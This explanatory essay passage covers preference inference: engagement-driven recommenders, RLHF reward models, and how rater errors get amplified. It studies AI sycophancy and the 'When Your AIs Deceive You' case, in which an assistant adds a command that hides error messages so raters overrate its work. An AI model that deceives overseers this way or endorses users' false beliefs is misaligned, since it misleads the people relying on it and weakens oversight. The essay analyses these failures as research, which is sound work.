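Evidence that commitments work has also weakened. In a well-known 2002 study, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that evenly spaced deadlines reduced procrastination. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, repeated one of their experiments and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance. This does not affect the estimates of β, because people can be present-biased even if deadlines do little to help them. But it removes one reason to think that people who seek deadlines know what is good for them.

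### When more engagement means less satisfaction

Online platforms infer preferences on a far larger scale than any of these studies, and recommendation was one of the applications that motivated the 2016 paper. Many platforms rank content by how likely users are to click, reply or keep watching. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare these platforms to a host who sees guests finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, even though some of them wanted it taken away.

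Their model divides the user into an impulsive part and a reflective part. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive part goes straight on to the next one. If it does not, the reflective part decides whether to leave. The reflective part gets an average value v from each item for as long as it is still interested, and its interest survives each item with probability q. Time spent on an item could have been spent elsewhere, at a value of 1. The expected results of a visit are

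Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Utility = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted to see. The second covers the items viewed after the reflective part has had enough, each of which wastes time worth 1. The user foresees this and stays away if a visit would have negative utility.

Suppose v is 3 and q is 0.8, so that the user wants to see five items on average. The platform can change only p, by choosing content that makes people want just one more:

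| p | Items viewed | Utility to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement rises as the user gets less out of each visit, until the user suddenly quits. It peaks at 15 items, where p is 10/11 and utility is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only p varies. They assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so the harm in the model comes entirely from treating users' behavior as their preference.

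Engagement can also rise because the content holds the user's interest for longer. In that case q rises, both viewing and utility go up, and the platform cannot tell this case from the other by the length of visits. Tempting content may also be better content. If v were 3 + p, utility would rise until p reached about 0.55 and then fall, so removing everything tempting would leave users worse off than keeping p at that level.

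Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths. When p is greater than q, satisfaction eventually falls as visits get longer, so even a small survey could reveal a problem that would not show up in a huge record of clicks.

### Asking users what they want to see

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

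Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones by 0.18. The algorithm's selection was angrier and more hostile to users' political opponents, and it made users feel worse about those opponents. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranking algorithm. Measuring time spent therefore makes the algorithm look better than users' own ratings do.

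Users did not dislike the algorithm's choices in general, as they should have if engagement mostly measured temptation. The audit supports the narrower conclusion that clicks and viewing time mislead about some kinds of content. It is a limited test of bias, though, because rating twenty tweets in a survey is unlike scrolling through them, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole.

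Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's tweets by the user's stated preferences. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the user's opponents stayed about the same. People who would rather not hear from their opponents may still feel that way on reflection, so a feed built on stated preferences can follow their values and still narrow what they see.

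Platforms seldom have such answers, because few users fill in surveys. Milli and colleagues describe an alternative by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, which uses data on when users return. The idea is that impulse keeps people scrolling, while the decision to return reflects what they got out of the last visit. This idea fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which the user's reflective part decides whether to visit and correctly predicts how the visit will go.

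The gym members' behavior suggests that people often predict their own behavior badly. Suppose p is 0.95 in the example above, but the user expects to leave after the five items of real interest. The user then sees 24 items per visit and gets a utility of −9, but opens the app again the next day because they expect a utility of 10. A platform that treated return visits as evidence of what users want on reflection would count this user among its most satisfied.

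## How deep reward modeling treats human error

Companies that train language models can pay people to say which of two answers is better, rather than rely on clicks or return visits. They use these judgments to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, and then use the scores to train the language model. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Like the Oxford project, it infers preferences from choices, but with a much simpler model of the person choosing.

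### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is softmax choice between two options with α = 1, so only the difference between the scores matters. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins 73 percent of comparisons, and if it is higher by 2, A wins 88 percent. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, a score predicts which answer people will prefer and is not the probability that the answer is correct.

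Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, explains how developers turn a language model into a reward model. They add a small layer that converts the network's final internal state into one number. They then show the network pairs of answers, one that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected, and adjust it to reduce the loss

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

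The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the shares of raters who chose each answer.

Next, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behavior. In the ideal case, the trained model gives an answer y with probability

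π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(w · r(y))

where π₀ is the original model, which researchers call the base policy, and w sets how strongly training pursues a high score.

### Ten percent random answers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this approach could train neural networks on difficult tasks. Raters watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better one. On the robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real reward function. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function.

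They changed the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for careless raters. Under the original formula, if one clip's score is 10 points higher, a rater will pick the other clip only about once in 22,000 comparisons. Real raters make some mistakes however obvious the answer is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of responses were random:

P(A over B) = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05

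The predicted chance of a mistake then never falls below 5 percent, so a single wrong click adds at most about 3 to the loss. The adjustment accounts for errors that are equally likely in either direction.

The formula adds up the rewards in a clip without discounting, which amounts to assuming that raters do not care when things happen within it. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues write that inferring the human's discount function would also be reasonable, an idea closer to the Oxford models. In clips this short, though, discounting would probably make little difference.

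The experiments also give a rough measure of how much human error hurt performance. On most of the Atari games, labels from people worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of labels computed from the true game score. They often worked about as well as 40 percent fewer computed labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the gap came from raters' mistakes, disagreement between raters, or the uneven rate at which labels arrived. In Qbert, the program trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But raters who depart from the official reward function are not always making a mistake. In the racing game Enduro, they rewarded any progress toward passing other cars, and the program did better than a similar one trained on the actual score.

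Researchers soon applied the method to text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) trained a reward model for a pretrained language model on people's choices between continuations of a passage. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's work on helpful and harmless assistants both used Bradley–Terry reward models trained on human comparisons, according to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026).

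### What developers use in 2026

The Bradley–Terry formula still dominates reward modeling, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026). In *Lecture 8* of a course based on his book, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairs labeled only "chosen" and "rejected." For early versions of Claude, Anthropic's raters used an eight-point scale that also recorded how much better one answer was. Reducing such ratings to a single winner discards that information.

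Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. For mathematics and programming, developers can check answers automatically, and *PaperGym* (2026) describes training on such checks as the dominant method for reasoning. For open-ended tasks, some developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. Others use generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a verdict. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a general shift toward these models because a bare score comes with no explanation.

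DeepSeek's V4 models illustrate the mixture. DeepSeek trained separate expert models for different domains, partly by reinforcement learning, then trained one model to combine their skills. Kili Technology, a data company, reports that a generative reward model replaced the usual scoring model for tasks that are hard to verify, which reduced the need for human labels. Anthropic says the training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aimed at the values in a written constitution.

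Automatic checks avoid rater error where they apply. Rubrics and written assessments make a judgment easier to inspect, but someone still has to decide which criteria matter, and a judge who cannot check an answer can misapply a good criterion.

### When most raters are wrong

Suppose raters compare two answers to a medical question. One answer is correct. The other is wrong but more persuasive, and 60 percent of the raters prefer it because they cannot check it. The loss is lowest when the model also predicts 60 percent, so the wrong answer's score must be higher by

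ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

With 100 raters the estimate might be 0.2 or 0.6. With a million it will be very close to 0.41, but the wrong answer will still score higher.

Assuming that 10 percent of the responses are random makes this slightly worse. The formula must now satisfy 0.9p + 0.05 = 0.6, so p is 0.61 and the gap grows to 0.45. The adjustment counts equal numbers of choices on both sides as careless, which removes a larger fraction of the minority choices, the correct ones in this case.

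Training then magnifies the gap. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives the wrong one 88 percent of the time at w = 5 and 98 percent of the time at w = 10. A simpler procedure, best-of-N, has the same effect. It generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. With eight attempts, it keeps a correct answer only if all eight are correct, which happens once in 256 cases.

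*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this. Training makes a behavior more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(w · r) among the original model's answers. How common the behavior becomes also depends on how common it was before training. If the original model gives the wrong medical answer 1 percent of the time, training at w = 5 raises this to 7 percent.

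Modeling what raters believe could reverse the ranking. Suppose 25 percent of raters can check the answers and always choose the correct one, while the other 75 percent choose the more persuasive answer 80 percent of the time. A persuasive wrong answer then wins 0.75 × 0.8, or 60 percent, of the comparisons. A persuasive correct answer also wins the informed raters' 25 percent, for a total of 85 percent. An observer who knows these rates can conclude from a 60 percent share that the persuasive answer is wrong, even though most raters chose it.

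The comparisons do not reveal the rates. The result would also be 60 percent if every rater understood both answers and 60 percent of them preferred the first. This is the ambiguity between preferences and planners again, and resolving it takes outside information. A developer could include questions with known answers and measure how often the more persuasive answer wins when it is right and when it is wrong. Applying those rates to new questions means assuming that raters can check them about as well as the old ones. This assumption is weakest for questions that nobody can answer yet, where a reliable reward model would be most useful.

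### Systematic errors in real preference data

The best-documented error is a preference for answers that agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that raters in existing human comparisons were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models have the same tendency. They took factual questions, added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The proportion was slightly higher when the user asked whether the model was sure of its first answer.

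The same figures mean that the reward models favored correction on most prompts. When Shapira and colleagues applied best-of-N, sycophancy fell on those prompts as the number of attempts grew, and rose on the others. A model fully trained on the reward became more sycophantic overall. Optimizing against a reward model can therefore make the same system more truthful on some questions and less truthful on others.

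A few clear corrections can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to each of two vague corrections 60 percent of the time, but prefer a third, well-explained correction to the agreeing answer 95 percent of the time. The agreeing answer wins two of the three matchups, but its average log-odds of winning are (0.41 + 0.41 − 2.94)/3, or about −0.7, so the reward model scores correction higher on average. Shapira and colleagues show that the direction of the bias depends on this average, not on how many matchups each side wins. Better explanations can therefore reduce the bias even if the raters stay the same.

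Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person shares the mistake. Users do both when a chatbot company trains on their ratings. The conjecture still needs a direct test.

Length is another systematic influence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models have favored longer answers, regardless of quality, since researchers first applied RLHF to language models. Training can turn a slight preference for length in the data into a large one. Model rankings based on human votes also change substantially when corrected for length.

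Removing the influence of length can make a reward model less accurate, because raters sometimes have good reason to want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Bu and colleagues (2025) that tested two corrections, one that balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers and one that scored length separately. Both lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where raters favored the longer answer. Developers can't tell from the comparisons how much of the preference for length is a mistake, so they have to decide that themselves.

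The paper names sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to interact with a correction for length. If long answers also tend to sound confident, a model that can no longer raise its score by writing more may raise it by sounding more certain. Lang and Forré cite evidence that people who lack time or expertise come to overestimate how well models trained on their feedback perform.

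### Raters who see only part of what happened

The way a task is displayed can give a rater a false belief. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages.

Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the rater, a hidden failure is worth −6 because hidden errors are harder to fix, and not attempting the installation is worth 0. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90 percent chance that it never attempted the installation. The rater therefore values the empty log at −0.6 and prefers it to the visible failure. Standard RLHF treats this judgment as an evaluation of what the assistant really did, so it rewards hiding errors.

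Lang and colleagues change one part of the choice formula. The probability of preferring an outcome now depends on the value the rater expects, given what the rater saw:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · (E[value | view of A] − E[value | view of B])))

They still model human choice as softmax. They cite Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's work as evidence that real people do not choose this way, but argue that real raters would cause problems at least as bad as those caused by the raters in their model.

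Within this model, they prove that when standard RLHF leads to worse behavior than the rater wants, the assistant either makes the rater overestimate its results more than the best policy would, sacrifices real value to make a good impression, or does both. They compare the second fault to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step. Raters encourage the first fault by being too trusting and the second by being too suspicious.

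They then trained policies in four simulated cases, using the correct model of the rater's beliefs. Standard RLHF failed in all four, and the belief-aware method found the best policy in three. One of the three successes was partly luck, because the feedback in that case was also compatible with bad policies.

Some ambiguity remains because different outcomes can look the same to the rater. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without the command that hides errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and values the log at 6, both could be worth 6, or the installation could be worth 2 without the command and 10 with it. An assistant trained on the second pair of values would always hide errors. No number of comparisons between logs can rule out the second pair, even if the developer knows exactly what the rater believes.

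Without this ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But the developer still has to know roughly what the rater believes after seeing each log, and nobody assigns a probability to every possible history of a complicated computer system.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a more realistic description, in which a rater thinks about a few features of what happened. Their example comes from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching the video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped the ball. A developer who knew this could attribute the reward to grasping, which the raters believed they had seen, and train the robot to grasp.

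In the model, the rater's judgment is a sum over features, each weighted by how much the rater likes it and how strongly the rater believes it is present. The developer can work out how much the rater likes each feature if the rater's beliefs vary enough between observations. If the rater always believes either that the hand has grasped the ball and is moving smoothly, or that it has done neither, the developer can learn only the combined value of the two features. An observation in which the rater believes that only one feature is present would let the developer separate their values.

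Lang and Forré suggest that later experiments adapt large pretrained models to represent what raters believe. The belief model could use different concepts from the rater's, as long as a linear transformation could convert its features into the rater's. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers the reverse problem, in which the AI system cannot see the user's beliefs, goals or mood. It estimates these states from the conversation and derives a limit on how far the inferred rewards can be from the true ones. Whether this improves on an ordinary reward model depends on how accurate the estimates are.

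### Goals and expectations in short clips

Raters who watch a short clip may also judge it by what they expect to happen next. A chess player will probably prefer a clip that ends with the capture of the opponent's queen, but only because the capture makes winning more likely. A reward model that scores only the events in the clip may learn to reward capturing queens as a goal in itself.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, separate the two by giving each clip a score with two parts:

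score = sum of rewards in the clip + V(final state)

V is how well the rater expects things to go from the final state onward. The learning algorithm estimates the rewards and V together from the comparisons, then trains the AI system on the rewards alone. Because V accounts for the rater's expectations, errors in those expectations don't affect the inferred rewards.

In one simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and reappear on the opposite side, so they valued the other corners highly. The two people gave different answers about the same clips, but the method inferred the same goal from both sets of answers. An algorithm that assumed that people's beliefs were correct could have inferred that the mistaken person wanted the robot in the wrong corner.

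The algorithm needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reach a typical error of 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. This is a lot for a grid with 25 squares, although Marklund and Van Roy made the test harder by excluding pairs of clips that ended in the same state. V cancels out in those pairs, so the algorithm learns faster from them.

Christiano and colleagues' experiments suggest that real raters do look ahead. The reward models learned to give positive scores to behavior that usually leads to a reward later. This may have helped training, but it means the scores combined the raters' goals with their forecasts.

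Marklund and Van Roy's algorithm can also infer the wrong goal if raters judge each move by how much worse it is than the best one available and are wrong about which moves are best. The algorithm has no term for temptation. V covers only what happens after the clip ends, so a rater who gives too much weight to the first second of a clip would make the early rewards seem larger than they are.

### Prospect theory and penalties

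Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, models people using prospect theory, a theory from psychology. It holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, and usually give losses more weight than equal gains. KTO uses a curve based on this theory in its training loss. It needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer, which is easier to collect than a comparison between answers.

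This is the most direct use of a known human bias in language model training, but it addresses a different problem from mistaken beliefs. Suppose 60 percent of raters approve of a persuasive wrong answer and 40 percent approve of the correct one. The wrong answer gets more approvals and fewer disapprovals, so it scores higher no matter how heavily the loss function weighs disapproval.

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction for sycophancy alone. It subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief, and sets the penalty just high enough that training does not make such answers more common. If the user believes the wrong medical answer, the penalty is 0.41. This cancels the wrong answer's lead in score, so training leaves both the wrong answer and the correct one as likely as they were before.

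Using the penalty requires a way to tell which beliefs are false and software that detects agreement. A language model in training may also learn to agree in ways the detector misses, for example by choosing which facts to mention. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version in training, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

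*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit preference data for errors from the rater's state as well as errors from the content of the answers. Such an audit could help a developer decide which judgments to trust before fitting a reward model.

### What has reached practice

Every Bradley–Terry reward model allows for random errors through softmax noise. Models of systematic error are used much less. KTO is available to developers, but Lambert lists it among the alternatives to pairwise comparison that they do not often use extensively. He also calls inverse reinforcement learning "oddly absent" from RLHF practice, given how similar the two problems are. Lang and colleagues, like Marklund and Van Roy, tested their belief models on simulated raters in small environments. Lang and Forré's work is theoretical.

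Developers have gone further by replacing human raters with AI judges that follow written principles, but they still need to correct for bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had Gemma, an open model from Google, compare answers guided by Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. It then fitted a reward model that adds up points for each item on a rubric, and this model gave positive points for sycophancy.

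Because the rubric had a separate item for sycophancy, the researchers could see the problem and correct it. They refitted the model under the rule that desirable behaviors could never lose points and undesirable ones could never gain them. The new model was less sensitive to users' stated opinions, and their other analyses gave similar results. The rule plays the same role as the Oxford model's requirement that α be positive. It comes from the researchers' judgment about what counts as a mistake, which contradicted the preference data.

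## Why reward modeling made little use of explicit bias models

The people who developed reward modeling knew about systematic human error. In 2015 Paul Christiano argued that a model of people's mistakes is the central part of preference inference. Two years later he led the work that trained robots and game-playing programs on human comparisons, which accounted for mistakes by assuming that 10 percent of the answers were random. Essays, papers and a grant report from those years give several reasons for not using richer models, and their dates help separate the reasons that led to this choice from justifications offered later.

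### A problem that perfect data would not solve

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano considered the problem wide open even in this form, and Mindermann and Armstrong later proved a theorem under much the same assumptions.

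Better predictions would not help, because a model that predicts a person perfectly also reproduces their mistakes. It might correctly predict the 5 days in 100 on which Fred will not smoke, but an assistant that acted as he does would still buy cigarettes for the other 95. To do better than Fred, the assistant has to know which parts of his behavior not to copy. A model of his mistakes would provide this information, but testing its predictions of his behavior cannot show whether it has identified the mistakes correctly.

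Christiano also doubted that anyone could write the model by hand. He expected that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be about as hard as describing human behavior completely. Asking what the brain optimizes would not help either, since the most likely answer is something like reproductive success. Cognitive science might also conclude that the question has no well-defined answer.

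This is a serious obstacle for a machine meant to outperform people at everything, but a smaller one for a limited correction. A shop that knew only that many smokers want to quit could stop sending Fred cigarette offers without modeling the rest of his mind. Christiano accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

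In the essay, Christiano calls inferring what users want a particularly promising general approach, and urges researchers who hope to control AI this way to pay special attention to modeling human mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman were modeling such mistakes that same year. Someone who accepted Christiano's argument might still have looked for a method that did not need to infer all of a person's values. His own later work is consistent with this, but he does not draw that conclusion in the essay.

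### Easier data and simpler programs

Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms need a list of states and actions, and a rule for how each action changes the world. Steinhardt and Evans mention several possible sources of data, including history books, YouTube videos and Facebook's logs, which hold trillions of data points. Somebody has to turn these into states and actions before inference can start, and the records are often incomplete. A video of two pilots, for example, shows only part of the cockpit, jumps forward in time, and may miss a nudge of the controls or a nod.

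Reward modeling can learn from comparisons between two clips or two answers without a demonstration of the task or a description of how the raters plan. Christiano's simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way.

Comparisons also removed the behavior that the Oxford model was built to explain. A rater who chooses between two finished answers makes no plan that they could later abandon, so hyperbolic discounting explains little about the choice. This explanation is inferred from how the two methods work. The 2017 paper does not give it as a reason, and even mentions that inferring the rater's discount function would be reasonable. The explanation accounts for the absence of Naive and Sophisticated planners, but not for the neglect of other errors, since a persuasive falsehood can mislead a rater who only has to pick A or B.

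The attitude of deep learning researchers is better documented. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was natural "in the era of deep learning" to suggest avoiding mathematical models of human behavior. They thought it hopeless to know exactly which bias a person is showing. But after mixed results with learned planners, they concluded that agents would need a middle ground between flexible learning and knowledge of human biases, at least for the foreseeable future. Reward modeling instead uses a large neural network to represent what people value and a one-line formula to represent how they choose.

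The amount of computation required is a good explanation for the limited use of bias models in 2017, but a poor one for later years. The Oxford team's exact enumeration could not have handled an Atari game, but by 2020 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues at MIT had a much faster way to infer the goals of agents with limited planning ability. Their method still needs a programmer to supply the possible goals and the rules of the world, and nobody has these for open-ended conversation.

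### Distrust of every bias model

Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem appeared after the 2017 comparison paper, so it cannot have caused that paper's choice, but it may have discouraged later work. Shah and colleagues cited both the theorem and Christiano's essay when they explained why data alone cannot reveal how someone plans.

However, the theorem is no reason to prefer softmax to a richer model. The Bradley–Terry formula also rests on an assumption about human error, that mistakes favor neither answer, and behavior alone cannot confirm it. Researchers who distrusted hand-written models of bias still used the simplest one available. One defense of this choice is that a simple model's failures are easier to understand.

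Rohin Shah, who led the 2019 work, had discussed ambitious value learning, the attempt to infer a utility function that a machine could safely maximize, in a series of posts a year earlier. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (Shah, 2018) argues that such a machine must correct for human mistakes, because otherwise it could do no better than people, and economic pressure would favor unsafe methods that could do better. But Shah thought people were so complicated that any specific model of their mistakes would be wrong. He still listed the Oxford papers and the online book among the approaches worth pursuing, because a model that is not too far wrong might be good enough.

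Shah also suggested assuming that what people say and what they do should mostly agree, and setting rules for cases where they conflict. For example, Fred says he wants to quit smoking but keeps smoking. Shah knew of no work on resolving these conflicts but was optimistic about it.

Shah also described ways to tolerate a flawed utility function instead of perfecting it. One is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top few percent of actions rather than always taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose a machine has 1,000 possible plans, and an error in its utility function gives a harmful plan the highest score. A maximizer will always choose that plan, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it. In language model training, the penalty for moving too far from the original model has a similar effect. Developers thus limited the damage from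 reward errors without modeling their causes, although there is no evidence that they took the idea from Shah.

The difficulty of the ambitious goal is the explanation with the clearest support in writing from the time. Christiano described this difficulty before reward modeling became popular. In January 2019, Shah's series moved on to narrow value learning, which aims to learn preferences for particular tasks.

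### From inferring goals to predicting deliberation

Evans and Stuhlmüller began to change direction before the 2017 comparison paper. Kumar lists two projects under way by September 2016. One, with David Krueger, aimed to use easily collected signals to predict human judgments that are harder to collect. The other, with David Abel, studied how a human teacher could help a learning system, especially where some actions are catastrophic or irreversible. So the success of reward modeling cannot explain why they turned to human judgments.

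The first project led to a technical report that seems to be the closest either of them came to a retrospective. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) describe building AI that decides as a human would at every step, as an alternative to building AI that shares human goals. They say this is promising only if the AI imitates people's careful judgments, and they cite their own two papers on biased agents in support. They do not say why they stopped inferring goals from behavior, and in 2017 Evans had still called inverse reinforcement learning a promising route overall. They thank Christiano for conversations about the project and cite several of his essays.

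This approach uses judgments people make after more time to think, in place of a model of their biases. A student may click on a video lecture that looks useful but reject it after checking the facts. A developer can train a system to predict what the student would think after checking, without modeling why the click was a mistake. Since careful judgments take longer to collect, the researchers wanted to learn mostly from quick ones.

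More than 800 volunteers made about 25,000 judgments on two tasks. In the first, they estimated whether one quantity was larger than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next 60 seconds, and then had another 180 seconds for a final answer. In the second, they judged whether politicians' statements were true, with periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds and access to a search engine.

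The table gives the algorithms' mean squared errors in predicting each person's final probability, where lower is better. In the columns marked "3%," the researchers hid about 97 percent of the slow judgments during training, so the algorithms learned mainly from fast ones.

| Prediction method | Estimates, all slow judgments | Estimates, 3% | Politics, all slow judgments | Politics, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
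| Always predict 50 percent | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Neural network for users and questions | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Standard recommendation algorithm (SVD) | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Average answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

On the estimation task, the recommendation algorithm kept almost three-quarters of its advantage over constant guessing after nearly all the slow judgments were removed. Evans and colleagues warn that the fast and slow answers were too similar for this to be a good test of learning from fast judgments. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds of the participants were equally skilled, which would leave little individual variation to learn. The regression method used neither the question's wording nor the person's identity,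 so it could not predict answers to a question that nobody had answered. Evans and colleagues concluded that progress on the problem might be difficult for now.

The experiment also provides little evidence about values, because both tasks had correct answers. In a third task, researchers judged how useful machine learning papers were for their own work, which depends partly on what each person wants, but too few volunteers took part.

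Predicting deliberation still assumes that careful thought brings people closer to what they value. This works for Fred, who would probably choose to quit after thinking for ten minutes, but it does not help someone who would still hold a false belief after ten minutes of research.

By then Stuhlmüller had moved to Ought, which worked on using machine learning for deliberation. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* presents the project as a step toward iterated distillation and amplification, a plan associated with Christiano. Amplification strengthens a person's judgment, for instance by giving them AI assistants, and distillation trains a fast system to predict the result. Developers then repeat the two steps. In the slides *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans compares this to AlphaGo, the Go program whose neural network learned to imitate the results of a slow search through possible moves.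 The slides describe an agent that takes whichever action would win the most approval after slow judgment.

### Can language models supply the missing model of error?

The 2018 team also tried language models, but they overfit the small dataset. Today's language models were trained on many accounts of people who give in to temptation, regret it and try again, so they might already contain the model of human error that Christiano thought nobody could write.

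Liu and colleagues tested part of this idea on 9,831 choices between gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. They asked language models to reason step by step and predict what a person would choose, then compared the predictions with people's choices and with the option of highest expected value:

| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
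| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the choices that had the highest expected value. GPT-4o's predictions were much closer to perfect rationality than Llama 3 70B's, but no closer to people's actual choices. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys rather than people, its predictions matched human choices better. They suggest that the models learned from books and articles whose editors had removed many of the writers' mistakes.

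The same models did much better at interpreting choices. They ranked Jern, Lucas and Kemp's 47 candy choices by how strongly each revealed a preference, and GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. It had apparently learned how people explain behavior better than how they behave. This is awkward for a reward model, which needs to correct for errors in people's behavior.

These models date from 2024, but newer results are similar in several respects. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes language models as consistent, rational, and unlike people in how they decide. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models acting as subjects in business experiments were biased in the same direction as people, but their decisions were closer to optimal on average. In one forecasting task, the best response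 to a surprising figure in a stable market was to ignore it. People moved their forecasts 59 percent of the way toward that figure, and every model moved its forecast less.

The pattern has exceptions. Bini and Jin (2026) found that larger and more advanced models become more rational in tasks about beliefs but more human-like in tasks about preferences. According to the review *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), language models discount the future more steeply than people do but choose more consistently between gambles. An observer that based its assumptions about human patience on such a model could therefore misjudge Fred in the opposite direction, as more impatient than he is.

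Most of these studies examine a model's choices, which are weaker evidence than its predictions. A chess master may foresee a beginner's blunders without making them. Liu and colleagues tested both choices and predictions and got similar results, but only for gambles, which involve no temptation.

Training a model as an assistant seems to make the problem worse. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that models match human behavior less closely after such training, across model families, sizes and training methods, with a larger effect in newer models. Models trained only to predict text keep getting closer to human behavior. A developer who wants to model human error should probably start from one of these.

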